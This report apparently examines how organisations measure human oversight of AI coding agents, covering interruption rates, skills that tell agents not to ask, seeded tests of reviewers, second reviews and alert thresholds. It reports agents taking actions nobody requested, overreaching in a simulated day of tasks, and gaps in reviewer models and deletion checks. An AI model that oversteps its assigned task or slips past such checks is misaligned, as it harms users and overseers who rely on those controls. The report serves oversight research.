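Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from public GitHub projects. They searched for wording about human oversight, labelled 2,097 passages by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. About one skill in 17 contained an instruction that loosened oversight. The largest group of these instructions, 33.9 per cent, used command options such as `--yes`, which suppress a program's own prompts. A further 27.4 per cent concerned asking for confirmation, and 16.0 per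 cent told the agent to keep going without stopping. About 70 per cent of the loosening instructions applied in all circumstances, not just in limited settings such as automated testing.

Skills probably explain little of the disagreement between the two studies. Claude Code used a skill in 28 per cent of its SWE-chat sessions. If each of those sessions used one typical skill from Sanko and Tian's collection, fewer than 2 per cent of all sessions would have loaded an instruction that loosens oversight (0.28 ÷ 17). Other skills include instructions for agents to ask more. Among the passages with oversight wording, 36.4 per cent tightened oversight and 13.3 per cent loosened it.

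That estimate is rough, because Sanko and Tian counted published files and did not measure how often people used them. Their classifier found only 61 per cent of the loosening passages in its test set, and 30 per cent of the passages it flagged were false positives. Popular skills may also differ from typical ones. Of the families of near-identical skills with loosening instructions, 2.4 per cent accounted for half of all copies.

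One skill can greatly affect the rate of agent-initiated stops within a company. If every developer installs a release skill that tells the agent not to ask for confirmation, these stops will fall even though the agent has not improved. The company should record which skills each session loaded so it can identify this cause.

### Pushback and security vulnerabilities

SWE-chat allows a rare comparison between intervention rates and a possible harm. Baumann and colleagues grouped sessions by who wrote the committed code. They ran Semgrep, which searches code for known insecure patterns, on each project before and after every commit. The last column shows vulnerabilities introduced minus vulnerabilities fixed.

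| Who wrote the committed code | Introduced per 1,000 lines | Fixed per 1,000 lines | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote at least 99% | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Person and agent together | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Person only | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Code written almost entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities at about four times the rate of code written only by humans. Yet users pushed back after roughly 46 per cent of prompts in all three groups. A manager who saw only the pushback rates would have had no reason to inspect the agent-written code more closely.

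A likely reason is that people push back on problems they can see. A user notices when a button does nothing, but a page that passes unsafe text to a database can look normal. Lack of effort is a less obvious explanation, because users typed more for each committed line in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. They kept 65 per cent of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 56 per cent in joint work. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share could mean either better code or less scrutiny.

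The comparison does not show that handing the work to an agent caused the vulnerabilities. Developers chose how to work, and they may have used agents alone for prototypes or unfamiliar languages. Two Semgrep rules produced 46 per cent of the findings, and the more common one concerns files that control automated builds. If agents wrote more of those files, their rate would rise even if their other code were as safe as a person's. Semgrep also flags suspicious patterns without establishing that anyone could exploit them.

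The vulnerability rate for agent-written code also comes from a small part of the data. The rate across all commits was 0.13 per 1,000 lines, very close to the human-only rate, so even allowing for rounding, the nearly all-agent group can have contributed at most about 6 per cent of the lines. A few unusual projects could therefore have strongly affected its rate. Any imported or generated files in large human-only commits could also have made the human rate look lower.

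The comparison also doesn't show that pushback is useless. Its pushback figures cover only Claude Code, while its vulnerability figures cover several agents, and both are averages for large groups. Sessions with more pushback might still produce safer code than similar sessions with less. To find out, researchers would need to match each session's pushback to the vulnerabilities in its commits and compare sessions on similar tasks. They would also need to separate complaints about security from complaints about appearance.

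### How developers supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They found four kinds of supervision: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched the agent in real time and talked most about reviewing its work afterwards.

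An interruption rate therefore does not measure most of what these developers did. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others split a job into small pieces so that each would be easier to check. Another read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system. Any of them could have supervised carefully and still had a low interruption rate. However, reviewing an agent's work afterward cannot undo a message it has already sent.

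When the developers intervened during a run, they often relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long running time. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. This reliance on rough cues fits Anthropic's finding that many people interrupt because Claude is slow or hanging. It also suggests that experienced users may interrupt when something looks odd, without following each step.

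Some developers found that an agent rarely recovered after a correction, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. If they restart in a new session, the log records one session with an interruption and another without, so a single failure can lower the average number of interruptions per session.

How careful developers were also depended on the project. One was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype whose design did not matter. The interviews cannot show how common any of these habits are, because the researchers deliberately chose frequent users and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers work. Agents have also changed considerably since mid-2025.

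### Telling the explanations apart

An organisation needs other evidence to decide what a low or high intervention rate means.

| Rate | Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent is reliable | Independent reviewers find few faults, including in difficult work |
| Low | The tasks are easy | The rate rises when the same people assign harder tasks |
| Low | People are not paying attention | They approve consequential actions within seconds or miss planted dangerous requests |
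| Low | People cannot intervene | Nobody is present, or the agent finishes before anyone could react |
| High | The agent keeps failing | Users correct the same error repeatedly or abandon the work |
| High | People are supervising closely | They stop consequential actions early, and later reviews find few faults |
| High | Requests are unclear or keep changing | Corrections mostly add missing information or change the goal |
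| High | The product is slow | Interruptions cluster during long waits |

Suppose two teams do similar work and each interrupt their agents in 2 per cent of turns. Over the next month, independent reviewers find serious faults in 1 per cent of one team's changes and 8 per cent of the other's. The second team's low intervention rate is clearly not a sign of a reliable agent. The team may have been inattentive, or the faults may not have been visible while the agent worked. A seeded test could help distinguish these explanations. The review has to be independent because a team that misses faults during a session may miss them again afterwards.

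Anyone reading intervention rates should also check whether people had a chance to intervene. Many turns end within 20 seconds, before a person could read what the agent is doing. Oversight can also fall when the work is difficult. On Anthropic's API, 87 per cent of tool calls in the simplest tasks appeared to involve a person in some way, compared with 67 per cent in highly complex tasks. One explanation Anthropic offers is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In Claude Code, however, people interrupted more often as tasks became more complex. A company could therefore see more interruptions per turn on hard tasks even though people were involved in a smaller share of the actions.

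### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, which occur when a test driver takes control or the car's autonomous mode shuts off. Readers often divided miles driven by disengagements and treated a higher figure as better. Claims Journal (2020) described the reports as the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States, but noted that the companies questioned its value.

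Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used miles per disengagement to criticise Nuro, whose figure fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Worse software could explain the fall, but so could harder routes or more cautious drivers. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies.

Companies could also count disengagements differently because each decided for itself what one was, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. Official descriptions of the rule also differ somewhat. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement meant a shutdown after a technical failure or when safety required one. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for changing the rules describes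 the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Under the broader reading, a company whose drivers took over at the first sign of trouble would look worse than one whose drivers waited.

The reports also left out a growing share of driving. Companies did not have to report disengagements by cars operating under deployment permits, which allow commercial service. Cars drove nearly half of the 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 without a test driver on board to take over.

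The DMV dropped disengagement reports in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, having concluded that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report more specific events:

- system failures after which a test driver had to take over
- driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane and need a person to move them
- sudden braking during tests, with set limits for speed loss, deceleration and duration
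- crashes, in the same format as federal reports
- total miles driven

Except for the one on sudden braking, these requirements also apply to deployed cars. A report on a stuck car must state how long it was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, so readers can judge the consequences as well as the number of incidents.

The industry had opposed expanding disengagement reporting and argued for measuring system failures, so the change also served its interests. The new measure may have its own gap, because a company may not count it as a system failure when a car misjudges a situation without any recognised malfunction and the driver takes over in time.

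Disengagements should have been easier to interpret than interruptions of a coding agent, because test drivers had to watch the road and the car continuously, whereas the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews rarely watched their agents. A mile is also a more consistent unit than a turn. An organisation that runs agents could follow California's example by recording specific events, such as a restored database, a revoked password or a withdrawn software release. It would also need to log the reason for each intervention and count consequential actions in place of miles driven.

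## Testing whether human oversight works

To estimate what share of dangerous actions a reviewer catches, an organisation has to check the reviewer's decisions in cases where it knows the right answer. It can plant those cases, have someone else re-examine a sample of approvals, or trace real damage back to earlier decisions. Logs of approvals and interruptions are not enough, because nobody has marked which logged actions were dangerous. Decision times and edits are easier to collect but give only indirect evidence.

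Asking reviewers how careful they are is no substitute for testing their oversight. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7 per cent of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

A seeded test places a harmless imitation of a dangerous request among real ones and records whether the reviewer refuses it. In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of one such test, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run if the tester approved. The testers knew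 they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode's reviewer model blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reported that the model alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked six, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
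| Model allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Chance variation matters little in a sample this large. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the testers' catch rate is about 12 to 16 per cent.

People would have added little as a backup to the model. They refused 5 per cent of the commands that the model allowed (6 of 116), compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. If either could have stopped any command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the model did alone. However, the testers were not working as a backup, and someone who sees only the few requests that a model passes on might read them more closely.

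The human catch rate also fell during the sessions, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points in a session. Anthropic does not say in its article whether the vendor chose those points at random. If people who approve quickly also get through more prompts, they would make up more of the late group, and the fall would overstate the effect of a long session.

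### How far the result applies to real work

The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. A developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read a command before approving it, so the catch rate in real work may be higher than 13.6 per cent. Knowing about the evaluation may have made some testers more careful and led others to assume that nothing in a test environment could do damage, so its overall effect is harder to predict. The testers' experience is also unclear, since the article calls them professional testers while a chart caption from Anthropic calls them "paid developers".

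The article does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Someone who refused 13.6 per cent of all prompts at random would have the same catch rate as the testers. The testers probably did better than chance, since Claude Code's users refuse only about 3 per cent of prompts, but the article should have included the figure for harmless prompts. It also omits how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the model's 89 per cent could depend on its answers to one or two of them.

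Clearly dangerous commands are also easier to catch than much of what goes wrong in practice. In March, an earlier version of auto mode's reviewer missed 17 per cent of real overreaching actions, compared with 11 per cent of the commands here. People might also miss more of the subtler cases.

Anthropic was about to replace manual approval as its default, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people approve dangerous commands. Outside researchers would need the commands and the session data to check the result. The study is good evidence that permission prompts can fail badly as a safeguard, but a company cannot use it to estimate how many dangerous requests its own staff would catch.

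A smaller experiment found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. People who saw only the ten actions that a model passed on to them blocked 53.9 per cent.

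The overreaching actions varied in seriousness. Among people who had to approve each action, 88 per cent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked 68 per cent of the overreaching actions.

Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's. They read plain descriptions of each action instead of commands, their only task was to supervise, and more than a third of the requests were overreach. The experiment lasted only about 11 minutes on average, so there was little time for attention to fade. Yan worked alone, without an institution, and the study had no formal ethics review.

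### Vigilance, repetition and rare dangers

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish several reasons why a reviewer might miss a dangerous request. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for an occasional signal, tends to decline over time. People also habituate, which means they respond less strongly to something that keeps recurring. And they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as in baggage screening, because they come to expect the next bag to be harmless.

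Wu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. Both conditions apply to a developer who answers prompts while writing code. Reliable automation can make the problem worse, because a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

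Anthropic's figures cannot separate these causes. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester had spent longer at the task, seen more prompts and found nearly all of them harmless. An experiment could separate the causes by keeping session length fixed while varying the number of prompts and the share that are dangerous. Breaks should help if the problem is time on task, fewer prompts should help if it is repetition, and planted tests might help if reviewers have stopped expecting danger.

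For the same reason, seeded tests can change the behaviour they measure. If staff see one real danger in every 1,000 prompts and their company plants one test in every 50 prompts, dangerous-looking requests become about 20 times as common, and staff might start looking for them. The measured catch rate would then overstate the share of dangers a team would catch without tests.

### Running a seeded test safely

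A company can run its own test on staff who supervise agents in their normal work. The safest design keeps the imitation request out of the agent's real actions altogether:

1. The security team writes imitations of mistakes that would be serious in that company, such as deleting a table of customer orders, along with harmless requests that look similar.
2. At a random point in a session, the harness displays one of them as an ordinary permission prompt.
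3. The harness blocks the displayed action whatever the person answers, records the answer and returns to the agent's real work.
4. The person learns afterwards that the request was a test and can explain the decision.
5. The log labels the request as a test, so it does not count towards the approval rate or set off a security alarm.

The commands should point to decoys, such as an empty database, in case the block fails or somebody copies a command and runs it by hand. The decoys need believable names. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) used AI models as stand-ins for human reviewers, and the models refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks. Excluding an artefact caused by placeholders in the test material, the figure was about 2 per cent. People may also refuse a request just because a file name is obviously invented.

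Suppose staff catch 6 of 40 dangerous-looking requests. The catch rate is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 29 per cent. The company can rule out a catch rate of 50 per cent, but it cannot tell whether the true figure is 10 or 25 per cent. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 15 to 30 per cent, it would need about 120 tests before the change and 120 after it. The interval also assumes that the tests are independent, and 40 tests on four people provide much less information about the whole workforce than one test on each of 40 people.

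The similar-looking harmless requests test whether staff can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If staff also refuse 4 of 40 harmless requests, their 15 per cent catch rate is barely distinguishable from the result of refusing one request in ten regardless of harm.

At one test per 200 prompts, a team that answers 400 prompts a week needs 20 weeks to reach 40 tests. If it switches to auto mode and answers ten prompts a week, it needs about 15 years. Such a team could instead run a simulated exercise like Yan's, in which a scripted agent has no access to real accounts. However, staff would know it was an exercise.

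Staff should know in advance that tests take place, though not when. If managers use individual results in performance reviews, people may start refusing anything unusual to protect themselves. That would raise the catch rate but also block useful work.

### Second review of a sample of approvals

Seeded tests cover only the dangers that the security team thought of. A second review of real requests that staff have already answered can find others.

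The sample should include refusals as well as approvals, and the second reviewer should not know which is which. Suppose staff approved 10,000 requests in a quarter, 200 of them on the company's list of hard-to-undo operations. Second reviewers read all 200 and find six that staff should have refused. They also read a random sample of 300 from the other 9,800 and find no mistakes. That result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 1 per cent among the 9,800, or roughly 98 wrong approvals.

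The reviewers then read the requests on the list that staff refused and judge that four were dangerous. Staff therefore caught four of ten, or 40 per cent:

catch rate = dangerous requests refused ÷ (dangerous requests refused + dangerous requests approved)

With only ten dangerous requests, the interval runs from about 17 to 69 per cent. Serious dangers are rare, so this method needs far more work than a seeded test to reach the same precision, but it uses real dangers.

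A second review can also show whether a bad approval came from carelessness or from an uninformative prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A second reviewer who sees only `python3 setup.py` may reasonably approve it. If that reviewer then reads the script and refuses, the company should change what the prompt displays before it blames the first reviewer.

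A model can do some of this work. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026), one company's model reviewed 20 turns by another company's coding agent and found at least one material problem in 8 of them. The confidence interval for that rate is 19 to 64 per cent, the researchers chose the tasks, and the model that judged the findings came from the same family as one of the reviewers. The result shows that a second model can find problems, but not how often ordinary turns have them. A second reviewer can also miss the same problems as the first, as happened in Anthropic's test, where people and the model let through the same 110 commands.

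### Decision time and edit rate

Very short decision times can rule out careful review. At about four words a second, a 40-word prompt takes ten seconds to read, so nobody could have read it properly in two. Long decision times are much weaker evidence that a review was careful. In Yan's experiment, people who saw all 18 actions spent about eight seconds on each, while those who saw only the ten that a model had forwarded to them spent about 12. The second group did not block more overreach, although its prompts may have been harder to judge.

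The edit rate is the share of an agent's work that people change before they accept it. It suits code, letters and reports better than permission prompts, which people usually either approve or refuse. Many edits have nothing to do with safety. For example, a clerk may rewrite the greeting in every letter an agent drafts but miss that the refund is wrong.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which Wang and colleagues cite on the limits of human attention, tested how well such signs of care match people's actual detection of defects. Each of the 36 participants received six short Python tasks and an agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks, the code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

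The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Nearly all of them did something beyond running the required checks, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced all 71 cases:

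| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did at least one further check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check. A log that counted further checks as supervision would have recorded 92 per cent of cases as supervised, more than twice the share in which anyone fixed the defect.

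People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing a defect also takes time, so this difference overstates how well time indicates attention. Pauses were a better sign of attention. Participants spent 62 per cent of the time without typing when they fixed the defect and 43 per cent when they didn't, which is consistent with stopping to read and think. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the tasks where people fixed the defect from those where they didn't.

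The results also suggest that attention fades quickly after an obvious failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence, because only six people contributed to the second figure. Still, it is a reason to space out seeded tests, since a test that comes straight after another may measure the alertness that the first one caused.

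The tasks were short, and some defects were much harder to find than others, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent. The participants were also reviewing finished code, whereas Anthropic's testers had to judge an action before it ran. The 39 and 13.6 per cent figures therefore cannot show which kind of review works better.

### Labelled outcomes

An organisation can also start from real damage, such as a leaked password or a database that had to be restored, and find the decision that allowed it. It then records what the reviewer could see, whether they noticed the problem and whether they could have stopped it.

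*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) did something similar with 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. Some reports had both problems. Such collections show why review failed but cannot give a catch rate, because people seldom report a dangerous command that they refused.

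Labels can also distinguish failing to notice a problem from failing to act on it. Wang and colleagues found that 72 per cent of their failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. In 31 per cent of the runs, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the faulty information or plan. The reviewers in these systems were other agents, but the same labels would work for people. If staff keep noticing problems too late to prevent them, more training in reading prompts will not help.

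Anthropic also used labelled outcomes when it compared flagged sessions, finding serious unrequested harm in 6.3 per cent under manual approval and 2.4 per cent under auto mode. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored 7 or more, where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic reports a gap between the two modes at every severity level it tested.

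Sample selection alone could produce such a gap. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions and serious harm occurs in ten sessions in each mode, so the two are equally safe. The safety systems flag all the harmful sessions, but they also flag some harmless ones, more often in auto mode.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful sessions, all flagged | 10 | 10 |
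| Harmless sessions flagged | 150 | 400 |
| Harm among flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

These invented numbers reproduce Anthropic's percentages exactly, even though the risk is the same in both modes. For example, longer or more ambitious sessions might trigger more false alarms, and Anthropic says that auto mode allows longer runs. Anthropic could remove this distortion by reporting harm as a share of all sessions, but users' choice of mode would still affect the comparison.

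### What would count as evidence under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that fixes software tests does not become high-risk simply because it runs without permission prompts.

The rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) explains that the later date is for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. The main obligations for high-risk systems remain generally unchanged, according to the law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026).

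Article 14 requires providers to supply a system in a form that lets the people responsible for oversight do certain things, "as appropriate and proportionate". It sets no minimum catch rate and does not generally require people to approve each action. An organisation could still use test results to show that its staff can do what the article describes.

| What overseers must be able to do | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
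|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | Attendance at a training course | Staff find planted faults of kinds the system is known to make |
| Detect anomalies | A log of approvals | A measured catch rate, with the rate of needless refusals |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | A warning in the manual | The catch rate holds up after a long run of correct results |
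| Intervene or stop the system | A stop button | Drills in which the stop takes effect before any damage |

Tests of human oversight can easily overlook timing. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop does not provide meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the consequential change. Catching every bad request in a test has little value if, in practice, the reviewer sees a payment request only after the agent has sent the money.

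*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), suggests that each bank state how independently an agent works and what limits it. A claim that people supervise the agent would fail if the approval logs showed reflexive acceptance. A high approval rate alone would not establish reflexive acceptance, but two-second approvals of complex requests together with a low catch rate in seeded tests would be convincing. Under the draft, changes such as a new model or wider access can also void earlier evidence, so the bank would have to test again.

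### Should people have to approve every action?

In its February study, Anthropic argued against rules that require people to approve every action, saying they would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its main evidence was that experienced users approve fewer actions but interrupt more often. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The August experiment strengthens this case, because a rule that produces hundreds of prompts could push reviewers towards the 5 per cent catch rate Anthropic found late in sessions.

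The alternative it prefers works less well when an action cannot be undone. If an agent is about to email a confidential file to the wrong customer, for example, the mistake can only be prevented before the message is sent. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends confirmation before steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. Anthropic similarly tells users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

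Such a rule need not produce many prompts. If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, as on Anthropic's public API, it would require 80 approvals per 10,000 actions. Companies can reduce that number by making actions reversible, for instance by saving emails as drafts or moving deleted files to a recycle bin. They can also ban some actions outright. Auto mode's reviewer, for example, is designed never to approve sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

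However, people do not necessarily read prompts more closely when there are fewer of them. One group in Yan's experiment wrote rules in advance, and most members chose "ask me" for most kinds of action. They answered about 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 for people who decided on each action individually, yet they approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40 per cent in the other group. The two groups did not see exactly the same requests, because "never" rules blocked some actions before they reached a prompt.

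The benefit of mandatory approval depends on the share of dangerous actions that the people giving approval catch. Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous, irreversible actions and a reviewer model blocks 89. If a person then reviews the other 11 and catches 5 per cent, as testers did with the commands that auto mode allowed, they will probably stop one or none. If they catch 60 per cent, close to the rate for Yan's participants, they would stop six or seven. A regulator that requires approval for irreversible actions should therefore also require seeded tests of the people who give it.

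## Setting alert thresholds and deciding what they trigger

Nobody has time to read every transcript, so an organisation needs rules for deciding what deserves a closer look. An alert threshold is a value of a signal, such as a number of interruptions or blocked actions, at which a person has to investigate or the software has to act. Setting one takes seven steps:

1. Sort the agent's actions by how much damage they could do.
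2. Measure the normal level of each signal for each kind of use.
3. Choose limits around that level.
4. Estimate how many false alarms the limits will cause and how many harmful turns they will miss.
5. Compare the number of alerts with the time reviewers have.
6. Decide in advance what each alert triggers.
7. Compare the alerts with what actually went wrong, and revise the limits.

### Sorting actions by consequence

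Hsu and colleagues' draft for banks sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by whether anyone can undo them. The table condenses those classes. Its last column shows one reasonable assignment of controls, since the draft leaves that choice to each bank.

| Actions | Can someone undo them? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and analysing data | Nothing to undo | Watch the rates |
| Drafting, recommending, writing internal notes | Yes | Watch the rates |
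| Merging code, closing a case, placing a hold on a card | Partly | Watch the rates and review a sample |
| Contacting customers, publishing | With difficulty | Ask a person, or delay sending |
| Moving money, filing reports with a regulator | No | Fixed rule |
| Changing permissions, deploying to live systems | No, and later risks may grow | Fixed rule |
| Creating other agents or giving them credentials | Depends on what those agents do | Fixed rule |

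Hsu and colleagues note that access to sensitive data can make a read-only agent considerably riskier, so a company might move access to payroll records or medical files to a stricter row.

The company should write down its classes, because reviewers may disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The model labeled 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer but only 45 as the "cautious" one. Human reviewers might agree more often on everyday work, since these were AI personas and Turan chose many of the actions because they were hard to judge.

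### Actions that need a fixed rule

An alert based on a rate cannot protect against an action that does serious damage the first time it happens. If an agent has never deleted a live database, the company has no normal rate of deletions to compare against, and an alert after the first one comes too late. Such actions need a rule that blocks them or asks a person every time, even when the agent's other metrics are good. For a similar reason, Hsu and colleagues set pass-or-fail conditions, and a high average score cannot make up for failing one.

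A fixed rule should cover at least these actions:

- moving money or filing anything with legal effect
- deleting shared data that has no tested backup
- sending secrets or customers' data outside the organisation
- changing permissions or security settings
- editing or switching off the logs and reviewers that supervise the agent
- starting other agents that have fewer restrictions

Auto mode's reviewer blocks many of these by default. Anthropic's original block rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. Newer versions also block attempts to alter session transcripts. However, a model applies these rules and sometimes makes mistakes.

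A deny rule in the settings is more reliable than an instruction in the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user can type "don't push" and the reviewer will block pushes, but it has to find that message in the transcript each time. If Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message, the limit may disappear. Deny rules also apply in bypass mode, although Anthropic now warns that an add-on installed by the user can still approve some calls that match a deny rule.

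Even fixed rules can have gaps. Claude Code looks for `rm` and `rmdir` commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, and no allow-rule can approve the ones it recognises. But the check misses some of these commands, and other programs can delete the same folders. Removing the agent's access is a safer way to prevent the worst outcomes. For example, an agent that has no password for the live database cannot delete it, whatever command or program it uses.

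### Baselines and control limits

For less dangerous actions, an organisation can compare each week's numbers with a baseline, which is the signal's normal level during a period with no known problems. Each permission mode and type of work needs its own baseline, for the same reasons that the dashboard shows them separately.

Suppose 50 developers run 2,000 turns a week and normally interrupt 5 per cent of them. The expected number of interruptions is 100. If each turn has the same independent chance of an interruption, the standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around that number, is:

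√(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 9.7

Control limits are often set three standard deviations from the expected value:

100 ± 3 × 9.7 ≈ 71 and 129

Chance alone would put the count outside these limits in about one week in 370. A week with 115 interruptions needs no explanation, but a week with 140 or 60 does. The low count may mean that people have stopped watching, or that a better model has given them less to correct.

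The limits have to be wider when there are fewer turns. They are 3.5 and 6.5 per cent for 2,000 turns, but 2.1 and 7.9 per cent for a holiday week with 500.

False alarms add up when an organisation watches many charts. Ten teams with four signals each make 40 charts, which would produce a false alarm about once every nine weeks. If the organisation narrowed the limits to two standard deviations to catch problems sooner, it would get nearly two false alarms a week.

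Wide limits also miss small changes. If the interruption rate fell from 5 to 2.5 per cent, the count would almost certainly drop below 71 in the first week. If it fell to 4 per cent, the chance of an alert each week would be only about 14 per cent, so the team would wait seven weeks on average for one.

### Alerts about one person

A manager might want an alert for any developer who never interrupts the agent. With 40 turns a week, the chance of no interruptions is:

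0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13 per cent

In a team of 50 who all supervise equally well, about six people would trigger this alert every week. Most of the manager's enquiries would be about people who had done nothing unusual.

With fewer than about 170 turns, the lower control limit is negative, so no count can fall below it. A developer would have to go about 130 turns, more than three weeks of work, without an interruption for the run to be as unlikely as a count below the team's lower limit. Even that would be weak evidence of inattention, because some careful developers prefer to review the finished work. Seeded tests are a better way to check an individual's attention.

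### Turns by the same person

The control limits of 71 and 129 assume that every turn is independent. But a developer whose test server is broken may interrupt the agent a dozen times in one afternoon for the same reason, so the weekly count varies more than the formula predicts.

The extra variation comes from changes in who is working and from anything that affects many of one person's turns in a particular week, such as a difficult project. Steady differences between people do not add to it as long as each person does the same share of the work each week, because the baseline already includes those who always interrupt often.

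The size of the effect depends on the correlation between one person's turns in the same week, written ρ. It is 0 if the turns are independent and 1 if they all go the same way. For m turns per person, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is multiplied by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each session has 40 turns and ρ is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, the variance is 2.95 times as large. The standard deviation rises from 9.7 to 16.7, and the limits widen to about 50 and 150. A team that kept the old limits would get a false alarm about one week in 12.

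Wider limits also make real changes harder to see. If the interruption rate halved, the expected count would be 50, right at the new lower limit, so the chart would flag the change in only about half of weeks.

A company can avoid guessing ρ by calculating the standard deviation directly from 20 or more ordinary weekly rates. When an alert occurs, the analyst should first check how many people contributed to it. Thirty extra interruptions probably have a local cause if one developer made them all, but suggest a problem with the agent if 30 developers made one each.

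### A worked length alert

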